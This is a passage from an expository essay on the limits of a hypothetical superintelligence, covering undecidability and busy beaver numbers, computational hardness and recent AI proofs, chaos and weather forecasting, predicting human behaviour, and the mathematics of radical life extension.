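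The first four values of BB(*n*) are 1, 6, 21 and 107. An online collaboration proved in 2024 that BB(5) is 47,176,870. BB(6) is larger than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below. Anyone who knew BB(*n*) could tell whether any program with *n* states halts by running it for BB(*n*) steps, because a program still running after that would never stop. A program that computed BB(*n*) for every *n* would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

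Mathematical proof has a similar limit. Mathematicians prove theorems from axioms, and nearly all ordinary mathematics follows from the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC. A fixed set of axioms can settle BB(*n*) for only finitely many *n* if a computer could list the axioms, they never lead to a contradiction, and they are strong enough to prove each step of a computation. If such axioms settled BB(*n*) for infinitely many *n*, a computer could determine whether any given program halts. For a program with 1,000 states, it would go through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one that gave BB(*n*) for some *n* of at least 1,000. The proven value would be correct, because a finite computation could refute a wrong value, and the axioms would then lead to a contradiction. The computer would run the program for that many steps and so learn whether it ever halts. The same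 procedure would work for programs of every size, but Turing proved that no such procedure exists.

ZFC, if it is consistent, cannot settle even BB(750), and the cut-off may be much lower. In 2016 the computer scientists Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described a machine with nearly 8,000 states that presumably runs forever, though ZFC cannot prove that it does. Others have since built machines with fewer than 750 states that search for a contradiction in ZFC and halt only if they find one. If ZFC is consistent, these machines run forever, but ZFC cannot prove this, because Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind cannot be used to prove their own consistency.

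Adding an axiom that ZFC is consistent makes it easy to prove that the machine looking for a contradiction in ZFC never stops. But the enlarged set of axioms is still fixed, so it cannot prove the value of BB(*n*) from some larger *n* onward. One could adopt the true value of BB(750) as an axiom, but one would have to know it first. A superintelligence might have a much better sense than people do of which new axioms are true. But if it is a program with a fixed starting point, it cannot forever keep finding true axioms that settle more busy beaver numbers, because the program would then compute all of them.

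Almost nobody needs to know BB(750), and no cure for a disease is likely to depend on it. Still, the result shows that a program cannot solve every theoretical problem, however long it runs.

### Problems that would take too long

Many problems have a method that is certain to work but would take too long. Suppose a removal firm has 400 boxes and wants to know whether some selection of them weighs exactly five tonnes. The firm could check every selection, but each box can be either included or left out, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ selections, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history.

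His estimate rests on a limit that quantum mechanics sets on the speed of any computer. A system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/(πħ) operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If a computer weighing one kilogram could devote all the energy in its mass to computing, it could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Even if trying a selection took one operation, it would need about 10⁶² years to try them all, and the universe is about 10¹⁰ years old. A computer twice as large could handle one more box in the same time. A quantum computer would need only about the square root of the number of tries, but that would still be more than 10⁶⁰ tries.

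A removal firm would not need to try every selection, though. If each box weighs a whole number of kilograms, the firm can keep a list of the totals it can reach, up to 5,000 kilograms, and update the list after looking at each box. That takes about 400 × 5,000, or two million, small steps, which a phone can do in less than a second. The number of combinations is therefore a very poor guide to how hard a problem is. This shortcut fails if the weights have hundreds of digits, because the list of possible totals can then grow as long as the list of selections. People who believe in superintelligence can reply that it would find another shortcut, and there has been some support for this view in 2026.

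3-SAT is a puzzle made up of conditions such as "A or B or not C", each with up to three yes-or-no variables. The task is to find out whether any set of answers meets all the conditions. Since 1999 computer scientists had generally assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that. The saving is only theoretical so far. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's paper, the result has no bearing on solving such puzzles in practice.

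### P versus NP

The most famous open question in computer science, P versus NP, concerns how far shortcuts can go. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin posed it independently in 1971. Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Checking a proposed selection of boxes is always fast, since the firm only has to add up the weights. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked fast (the class NP) can also be solved fast (the class P). The boxes and 3-SAT are among the hardest problems in NP, so a fast method for either would yield one for all the rest. The new 3-SAT algorithm is not fast in this sense, so it does not settle the question.

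Most experts think that P does not equal NP. Some people thought a proof from the October release illustrated why. It settled a problem in number theory about Landau–Siegel zeros that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, yet it was only eight pages long. 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) reports that the mathematician Ben Green shortened it to five. An expert can check five pages in a few hours. The number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman took such proofs as a strong hint that finding is harder than checking. But the hint is weaker than it looks, because an AI found this proof without much trouble, so decades of human failure may only show that the search was hard for humans.

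Better evidence came the week after Alpöge's announcement. On November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Part of it concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Determinants of large grids are fast to calculate. Calculating permanents, which differ only in having no minus signs, requires a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

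Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP had raised it to 96. He added that both new proofs end with diagonalization, the technique used in the Contrary and Checker argument, and wondered whether a proof of P ≠ NP might come within a week or a year.

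If P turned out to equal NP, that might still not help a superintelligence. Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) cautions that such a proof need not supply a shortcut quick enough in practice. A method that took *n*¹⁰⁰ steps would formally count as fast, but for 400 boxes it would take about 10²⁶⁰ steps, far more than trying every selection.

A proof that P does not equal NP would rule out any fast method that solves every case, but it would still allow methods that solve most of the cases people meet or come close to the best answer. A delivery company does not need the shortest possible route if it can quickly find one that is one percent longer. But getting close can also be hard. Suppose a teacher wants to divide a class between two rooms to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. A fast method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8 percent as many pairs as the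 best division would. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that no fast method can guarantee 88 percent unless P equals NP.

Some of AI's greatest successes in 2026 were proofs that a task cannot be done quickly. One concerns multiplying two square grids of numbers, which computers do constantly when they train and run AI models. With the schoolbook method, doubling the side of the grids multiplies the work by 8. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the work need grow only as the side to the power of 2.25, but that no exact method can do better. For very large grids, doubling the side therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 at best, and that limit would apply to a superintelligence too.

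### Whether a solution is enough

Many mathematicians deny that a proof alone gives them what they want. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on September 11, 2026, contains a declaration by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. In the past, solving a famous problem almost always took a new idea, which others then studied, simplified and taught to students. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce the answers without the ideas. According to *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* in the Hindustan Times, one of the medallists, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compared this to dropping somebody on the summit of Mount Everest.

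People can learn from failed attempts at a proof. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at the age of about 11. He got nowhere near a proof, but he found that the gaps between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61) grow by 12, then 18, then 24, rising by 6 each time. He then discovered a similar rule for every power. He would have had little reason to look for these patterns if someone had given him the proof.

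The declaration came three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for flowing fluids can break down. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician James Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen later found that the Lean code did not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, so mathematicians can be confident of the result without finding the reason for it in the paper. Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand every argument in his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Reading the proof at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590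 days.

In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argued that mathematicians have long relied on theorems they have not fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which human mathematicians worked out over decades, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one of them can fully absorb. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agreed that understanding matters more than results, but thought it strange for a profession that rewards people for publishing papers to blame machines for being good at it.

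AI proofs do not have to be long or obscure. The retired mathematician Tom Verhoeff spent months working with AI on a sixty-year-old conjecture about rearranging coloured objects, and produced a proof of about 150 pages. He then asked Claude to start afresh. IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026) reports that within hours Claude had two new ideas and a proof of fewer than 30 pages. If that becomes normal, people may soon stop complaining that AI proofs are unreadable.

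The medallists' point would still hold. Alpöge and Claude have solved the problem if it is whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but if the problem is that people do not understand the primes, it is partly a practical one. People have to learn, and the limiting factor is human time and attention. A superintelligence could write the clearest textbook ever on the zeta function, but a student would still have to work through it.

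## Predicting the weather and human behaviour

A planner whose plans never fail must know what every action will lead to, so the argument for unbounded intelligence depends on foresight. In the best-known version of this idea, Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814) imagines an intellect that knows all the forces of nature and the position of every particle at one moment. If it could also analyse all this information, Laplace wrote, "nothing would be uncertain" and it would see the future as clearly as the past.

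Laplace didn't expect anyone to become such an intellect. He thought astronomy gave a feeble idea of it, and that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from it. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, don't think the world is as predictable as Laplace suggested, even for a mind with unlimited computing power and memory. If it were, they point out, a sufficiently intelligent agent could use that regularity to excel at almost anything.

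Unlike Laplace's intellect, which knows the starting state exactly, a superintelligence would have to measure it, and its measurements would be slightly wrong. According to Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty*, physicists before the 19th century assumed that rough knowledge of the present gives rough knowledge of the future. That assumption works well for eclipses but fails for chaotic systems, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially.

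### Errors that double

Even a simple rule can be chaotic. Suppose a rule doubles a number between 0 and 1, then subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more. Eight rounds of this turn 0.300 into 0.800, but turn 0.301 into 0.056. The rule isn't random, and anyone who knew the starting number exactly could work out all the later ones. But any error in the starting number doubles every round, so a mistake in the third decimal place ruins the forecast after about eight rounds.

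If an error grows at a steady exponential rate λ, a forecast stays useful for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(tolerated error / initial error)

When errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately then adds about 20 days to the forecast, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Another 20 days would take another thousandfold improvement. Extending the forecast by a year would require shrinking the initial error by a factor of about 10⁵⁵. If forecasters now knew a storm's position to within a kilometre, they would need to know it to within 10⁻⁵² metres, which is far smaller than a proton (about 10⁻¹⁵ metres across).

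Two days is a realistic doubling time for errors in weather forecasts. According to Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory, estimated that errors in large storms double in about three days. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) found a doubling time of 33 to 37 hours in AI weather models.

A superintelligence could build better instruments and better models, but each improvement would let it predict only a little further ahead. It would also run out of improvements. As Heninger and Johnson point out, every instrument has limited precision, every calculation has some numerical error, and nothing is completely isolated from its surroundings. Heat makes molecules move at random, and quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can know both the position and the motion of a particle. They argue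 that uncertainty on the scale of atoms can make large-scale motion unpredictable surprisingly soon.

The formula does not limit an unbounded intelligence, because its initial error is zero by definition. Whether it could then predict the whole future depends on whether the laws of nature are deterministic, which physicists and philosophers still dispute. But a mind that has to learn about the world by observing it always starts with some error.

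### Why better measurements may stop helping

According to the formula, forecasters can see as far ahead as they like if they measure well enough. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that this may not be true of the atmosphere. He proposed that two states of such a system that differ by a small observational error will, within a limited time, differ as much as two states picked at random, and that making the error smaller would not lengthen that time.

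His reason was that errors in small things grow faster. An error in a single cloud doubles sooner than an error in the storm around it, and an error in an eddy inside the cloud doubles sooner still. Palmer works through an example. Suppose a computer model divides the atmosphere into boxes and can forecast storms seven days ahead. Halving the size of the boxes lets it follow smaller movements of air, but if errors in those movements grow twice as fast, the gain is only three and a half days. Halving the boxes again adds a day and three quarters. However often the forecasters do this, the total never exceeds

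7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

*Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) describes the same effect with a growth rate that depends on the size of the error. In turbulent air, an error of size δ in the wind speed grows at a rate of about ε/δ², where ε is the rate at which the turbulence uses up energy. An error half as big therefore grows four times as fast. Putting this rate in place of the constant λ changes the horizon to

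T = (tolerated error² − initial error²) / 2ε

If a forecaster's initial error is a tenth of the largest tolerable error, the forecast already lasts 99 percent as long as any forecast could. Perfect instruments would add the last 1 percent, whereas under the first formula they would let the forecast extend indefinitely.

Whether the real atmosphere has such a limit depends on how much energy its small movements contain. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, explain that in Lorenz's model, with the energy distribution he thought realistic, an error takes about 37 percent less time to spread each time the scale halves, so the times add up to a finite total. With much less energy in the small movements, the times would hardly get shorter and the total could grow without limit. They also note that the limit would disappear for a model detailed enough to include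 the scale at which the air's viscosity smooths out eddies. They consider such a model practically impossible, and a superintelligence with a big enough computer to run it would still have to measure the air that finely all over the world.

When Palmer wrote about Lorenz's limit, nobody had derived it rigorously from the equations of fluid flow. He connected it with the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI's model has since solved, but that problem is about whether the equations can break down, not how fast errors spread in real air. Some meteorologists doubt that tiny errors are the main problem. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms and found that the largest initial errors were in the broadest weather patterns. If those errors are usually what spoils a forecast, better measurements could still help a lot.

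### Two weeks or thirty days

The idea that nobody can forecast the weather more than about two weeks ahead is older than Lorenz's paper. It came from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Later estimates of the limit were only slightly longer. According to a 2019 estimate, cutting today's measurement errors to a tenth would make forecasts for the middle latitudes useful for about 15 days.

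Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They chose 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. For each one, they repeatedly ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and changed the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error. At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had on average 86 percent less error than forecasts from the ordinary starting conditions, and the least improved had 77 percent less. They ran 61 of the forecasts for longer and with more precise arithmetic. These stayed useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard, and were still measurably better than the ordinary forecasts after 33 days.

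Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim used the weather of the following weeks to find the right starting conditions. But they found such conditions in all 732 cases, with changes about as large as the ordinary errors in weather records. If errors too small to measure always ruin a forecast within two weeks, no starting conditions should have worked for a month.

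However, the changes might have made up for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting the record of the weather. Vonich and Hakim checked this by giving their improved starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. After four days, the error fell by 21 percent in Pangu-Weather and 62 percent in GraphCast, so much of the improvement seems to have been specific to GraphCast.

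Their November 2026 follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), weakened the result further. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 percent, compared with 79 percent from changing the starting conditions. Because the two changes work about equally well, the improvement doesn't show whether the starting conditions or the model was wrong. Vonich and Hakim also worry about overfitting, in which a model matches one stretch of weather without representing weather in general any better. They now regard the 30-day result as less certain evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for longer.

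AI weather models may also be a poor tool for this test. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that these models lack the rapid growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described, because the data they learn from leave out small, fast movements of air. One version of Pangu-Weather, which moves forward 24 hours at a time, makes skilful forecasts for 9.3 days. In another, which moves forward an hour at a time, small errors grow much more like they do in physics-based models, and its forecasts are skilful for only 2 days. Vonich and Hakim can reply that they compared GraphCast with the real weather of 2020, which included all the small movements. Their result is a good reason to doubt the two-week limit, but a skilful month-long forecast made in advance would be much stronger evidence.

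People have been badly wrong about the limits of forecasting before. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take 10³⁰ years of data. AI models now do it with about 40 years. One reason is that they learn the average effect of small movements on large ones without tracking each small movement and its errors. Sotala similarly argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that although prediction in general has real limits, that doesn't mean humans are near them.

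Laplace's intellect was also supposed to know the past. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained AI models to run the weather backwards, and these were skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Friction and mixing wipe out differences over time, so many different pasts lead to almost the same present. Someone who finds a cup of lukewarm tea can predict quite well how warm it will be in an hour, but can't tell how hot it was when somebody poured it.

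### Brains and life stories

Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable for any mind, and they suggest that this would make people harder to manipulate. They report that single neurons, small networks of neurons and the neurons in sense organs can all behave chaotically, though each can also behave in a regular way. They don't know whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. It is also unclear whether uncertainty at the scale of atoms grows until it affects what a person does, or whether some regular process in between stops it.

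Some of what people do would be predictable even if the brain were chaotic. A shopkeeper can't predict the exact movements of a customer's fingers, but can be almost certain that the customer will take the change. Much of what one would want to know about people is of this second, more predictable kind. Prediction is difficult when a small difference decides something important, such as whether an undecided juror votes to convict.

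Human experts have a poor record at predicting human behaviour. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which weather forecasters, astronomers and livestock judges perform well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers, stock brokers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Shanteau attributed the difference to feedback. A weather forecaster does the same task every day and finds out the next day whether the forecast was right, while a parole officer may wait years to learn how a decision turned out and never learns what would have happened otherwise.

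An AI could study the outcomes of a million old parole decisions in an afternoon, so it wouldn't have to wait for feedback as a new parole officer does. But it could learn only from what people wrote down, and those records wouldn't show how prisoners who were denied parole would have behaved outside.

In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results were published in 2020, 160 teams of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the child was 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had data on more than 4,000 families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected between the child's birth and the age of nine. The best entries explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and material hardship, but only about a twentieth for the other outcomes, and did hardly better than a simple formula with four variables.

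The teams used methods from several years ago, and a modern AI system might do better with the same files. But the size of the errors depended much more on the family than on the method, which suggests the files lacked the information that mattered. If a girl's grades fell because her best friend moved away when she was 13, no reader, however intelligent, could have learned that from a file that ended when she was nine. A superintelligence that could watch the family every day would know more, but it would need the family's permission or have to watch them without it.

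### Forecasts that make themselves wrong

Some predictions fail even when the forecaster knows everything relevant. Suppose a machine has a red lamp, a green lamp and a keyboard. A forecaster types in which lamp will light, and the machine lights the other one. The wiring is simple enough for a child to understand, but nobody can type in a correct forecast. Philosophers call such a machine a counterpredictive device, and it works the same way as the program Contrary in the halting problem.

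The forecaster can still know what will happen. If she types "red", she can write "green" on paper and be right. She fails only when the machine sees the forecast she is trying to make correct. People can react to a forecast in the same way. If a trusted forecaster announces that a road will be jammed at five o'clock, many drivers will take another route and the road may be clear.

A forecaster can allow for people's reactions to her forecast if they change gradually with the number she announces. Suppose 10,000 people would go to a beach if nobody announced anything, and one person stays away for every two people in the announced figure. If the forecaster announces 10,000, only 5,000 will come. If she announces 6,667, about 3,333 will stay away and the forecast will be right. There is no such middle value for the lamps, or for a person determined to do the opposite of whatever the forecaster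 announces.

In 2008 the physicist David Wolpert proved a more general limit. Any device that answers questions about a world it is part of has some yes-or-no question it can't answer correctly. An example is "Will your answer to this question be no?" Answering yes is wrong because the device didn't answer no, and answering no is wrong because it did. The proof doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the device's speed.

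Wolpert also showed that two devices cannot both predict each other completely if people can choose each device's question independently. Suppose somebody asks device Alpha whether device Beta will answer yes, and asks Beta whether Alpha will answer no. Beta will be wrong whenever Alpha is right. If Alpha correctly answers yes, then Beta answers yes, which is wrong because Alpha did not answer no. If Alpha correctly answers no, then Beta answers no, which is wrong because Alpha did answer no.

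Laplace avoided this problem by imagining an intellect that only observed the world. A superintelligence that publishes its forecasts, acts on them or shares the world with a rival is part of what it has to predict. This hardly matters for most practical purposes, since few people need a machine to predict its own next answer. It matters more in markets and conflicts, where each side tries to guess what the other will do and has good reason to do what the other doesn't expect.

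### Steering without foresight

A superintelligence might not need to see very far ahead, because controlling something usually takes much less foresight than predicting it. Nobody can predict which way a broomstick balanced on a palm would fall a minute from now, but with some practice people can keep it upright by watching it and moving their hand to correct each small error before it grows.

Suppose a pilot wants to keep a balloon above a town, and any error in its position doubles every two days. Without correction, an error of one kilometre grows to 32 kilometres after ten days and, if the doubling continues that long, to more than 32,000 after thirty. If the pilot measures the position to within a kilometre every day and steers back, the error grows to only about 1.4 kilometres before the next correction. The pilot can therefore keep the balloon there for years without predicting its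 position more than a day ahead.

The same reasoning weakens the hope that chaos in the brain protects people from manipulation. A good salesman watches the customer's face and changes his pitch when it isn't working, so he doesn't need to predict the whole conversation in advance. A superintelligence could do the same, probably with much more skill.

But feedback only helps someone who can see the error in time and has the means to correct it. Meteorologists can track a hurricane hour by hour, but they have nothing strong enough to push it back out to sea. Some mistakes also cannot be corrected once they are discovered. A parachutist who discovers in the air that she packed her parachute badly cannot repack it.

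Chaos might let a superintelligence change the weather with less force, because small disturbances grow just as small errors do. In principle, a slight disturbance could turn a storm away from a city a week later. To choose the right one, the superintelligence would have to forecast the storm with and without that disturbance, so the method could work only within the forecast horizon. The superintelligence would also have to allow for all the other slight disturbances that week, including those it had not measured.

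Statistics are often predictable when single events are not. With the doubling rule, someone who knows the starting number to three decimal places can't tell what it will be after fifty rounds. But for nearly every starting number, about half of the later numbers will be above 0.5. Similarly, an insurance company needs to know how many of its customers will have a car crash this year, but not which ones. Climate scientists rely on the same difference to project average temperatures decades ahead. Heninger and Johnson accept that this works for relatively simple chaotic systems, but warn that in others the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

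Some parts of the weather also change slowly enough to be predicted further ahead. According to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), its 2013 system could predict the Madden–Julian oscillation, a pattern of tropical rain that moves slowly eastwards, about 27 days ahead. It could predict sea temperatures linked to El Niño months ahead. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) trained an AI model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. The model's forecasts were about as good as ECMWF's physics-based ones, and better by several measures five to six weeks ahead.

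AI models don't automatically get the statistics right, however. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine models for a simulated year. Some runs became numerically unstable, some drifted away from realistic conditions and some stopped reproducing the seasons. The stable models kept producing new weather from their starting conditions.

Reliable probabilities are often enough to act on. Palmer explains that forecasters typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions and count how many lead to an event such as a flood. Relief agencies used to wait for a disaster before sending food and medicine. Some now choose a probability in advance and send supplies as soon as the forecast probability exceeds it. If sending boats early costs $1 million and saves $5 million when a flood comes, it pays to send them whenever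 the chance of a flood is above 20 percent. A superintelligence with better forecasts would make fewer unnecessary trips, but it would still sometimes send boats when no flood came.

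## Eternal life

If doctors learned to stop ageing, people would still have accidents, and anyone who lived long enough would have a fatal one unless the risk kept falling. In the same way, an insurance company can't tell which customers will crash this year, but it can be sure that nearly everyone who drives for long enough will crash at some point.

The phrase "eternal life" covers three goals. The first is ending ageing, so that the risk of death no longer rises as people get older. The second is living for thousands of years, which also requires making the remaining risks very small. The third is never dying, which requires some chance of escaping every danger for all time, including whatever finally happens to the universe. Ending ageing is the most modest of the three, and it was on Bostrom's 2003 list of technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop.

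### Ending ageing

In the best-known forecast, quoted in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, Amodei expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He thinks this could double the human lifespan to 150. He considers this "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled during the 20th century, from about 40 years to about 75.

Amodei doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into a single year, but in a remark that Lockwood quotes with approval, he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, an average of at least 100 a year. The two views are consistent if the obstacle is delay, because even thousands of experiments run in parallel would give no results until the cells and animals had time to respond.

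The 20th-century rise in life expectancy is weak evidence that people could live to 150, because much of the gain came from saving children. A three-year-old who survives diphtheria may live another 75 years, but a man of 85 who survives a heart attack may live only another five, because something else soon kills him.

*Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), by the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues, examines deaths between 1990 and 2019 in some of the countries where people live longest. Average life expectancy rose over those years, but the rise slowed. The maximum lifespan did not increase, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). Olshansky and colleagues expect at most 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men to reach 100 unless somebody finds a way to slow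 ageing considerably, according to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*.

Curing diseases adds little to lifespan because the risk of dying rises so quickly with age. In rich countries, an adult's risk of dying within a year doubles about every eight years. If medicine halved that risk at every age, each person would have the risk of someone eight years younger, and would gain about eight years of life. Slowing the rate at which the risk doubles would add much more.

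| Change from the age of 30 onwards | Age by which half have died |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Medicine halves the risk at every age | 88 |
| The risk doubles every 16 years instead of every 8 | 114 |
| The risk stops rising | About 900 |

Olshansky accepts the point. Flood, in *Life Expectancy Growth Slows, Focus Turns to Healthier Aging*, quotes him as calling the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall", meaning that research on the biology of ageing could break through it. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* argues that it would be foolish to bet against such research for a whole century, since past medicine treated the diseases of old age without treating their causes. Amodei and Olshansky could therefore both be right. They would disagree only about how soon anyone will slow ageing, which nobody can predict from records of people who aged at the normal rate.

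Human trials of rejuvenation are at an early stage. In January 2026 the American company Life Biosciences announced that regulators had cleared the first human trial of partial reprogramming, which uses three genes to return old cells towards a younger state. The trial is mainly meant to test whether the treatment is safe in patients with glaucoma or another disease of the optic nerve. Even complete success would rejuvenate only the optic nerve.

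If a treatment strongly slowed ageing throughout the body, researchers might be able to show quite quickly that it works. Suppose 5 percent of untreated 80-year-olds die each year and the treatment halves that. In a trial with 1,000 people in each group, about 50 untreated and 25 treated people would die in the first year, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But to confirm that the treatment lets people live to 150, researchers would have to follow an 80-year-old for 70 years, unless they could find an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

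In a later interview, Amodei suggested that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, answers that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier to progress. Better drugs would allow smaller trials, because a trial needs only about a quarter as many participants to detect an effect twice as large. But recruiting those participants and watching them for late side effects would still take time.

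### Living for thousands of years

Bostrom (2026) estimates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people would live about another 1,400 years on average if rejuvenation kept their risk of death at the level of healthy young adults. In developed countries, between 0.05 and 0.08 percent of healthy people aged 20 to 25 die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. At a constant annual risk of 0.07 percent, the average remaining lifespan would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,429 years.

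Most people would not get that long. The chance of surviving *t* years is

(1 − 0.0007)^*t*

so half of them would die within 990 years. Only about one person in 1,100 would reach 10,000 years, and about one in 1.2 million would reach 20,000. A few very long lives pull the average up.

Bostrom calls his figure conservative because a superintelligence could also prevent many infections, accidents and suicides. If it cut the yearly risk of death to a tenth, or 0.007 percent, about half of all people would reach the age of 10,000. But people would choose some of the remaining risk themselves. Some ride motorcycles or climb mountains knowing the dangers, and a superintelligence could make both activities safer but couldn't abolish them without the riders' and climbers' consent. Some people might give them up anyway because they would have 1,400 years to lose.

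Bostrom uses this number in an argument about whether to build superintelligence at all. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If they would have 1,400 with superintelligence, launching it at once raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97 percent. If it added only 20 years, the limit would fall to about 33 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that rejuvenation works and arrives promptly, which Amodei and Olshansky leave open. The calculation also treats a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years as a fair exchange for a certain 40, and few people would make that trade for themselves. Bostrom's fuller models give less weight to distant years, but he still finds that high risks are often worth accepting.

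### Why a small risk is still fatal

Nobody in Bostrom's calculation lives forever. If the yearly risk of death stays constant, the chance of still being alive shrinks towards zero over time. Even at a risk of one in a billion per year, everyone would eventually die, after a billion years on average.

A person can have a chance of living forever only if their risk of death falls fast enough that the risks of all future periods add up to a finite total. Suppose the risk is 10 percent in the first century and halves every century after that. These risks add up to 20 percent, and the chance of surviving all of them is about 81 percent. Now suppose the risk in each century is 10 percent divided by the number of the century, which gives 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 percent in the first four. This risk also falls towards zero, but the sum grows without limit. Half of the people facing it would live for more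 than 50,000 years, but their chance of living forever would be zero.

It is hard to see how a single body could meet this condition. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, point out that some random events cannot be treated. They write that anyone who waits long enough will find that their head spontaneously "quantum-tunnels" away from their body. Someone who foresees a falling roof tile can step aside, but foresight would not help someone whose brain atoms were about to separate.

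### Backup copies

Sandberg and Armstrong propose making copies of the person and storing them in different places. Suppose each copy has a 10 percent chance of destruction in any century, independently of the others, and the survivors replace every lost copy. With three copies, the chance of losing all of them in the same century is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. This is much safer, but the risk stays constant, so all three copies will eventually be lost in the same century.

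The number of copies therefore has to grow, but it can grow extremely slowly. Let μ be the chance of losing one copy in a given period and *N*(*t*) the number of copies in period *t*. The chance of losing them all is μ^*N*(*t*). Sandberg and Armstrong show that it is enough for the number of copies to grow with the logarithm of time:

*N*(*t*) = log*ₐ*(*t*), where 1 < *a* < 1/μ

The chance of losing every copy in period *t* is then *t*^(−*b*), where *b* = ln(1/μ)/ln(*a*). Since *a* is smaller than 1/μ, *b* is greater than 1, so the risks over all periods add up to a finite total.

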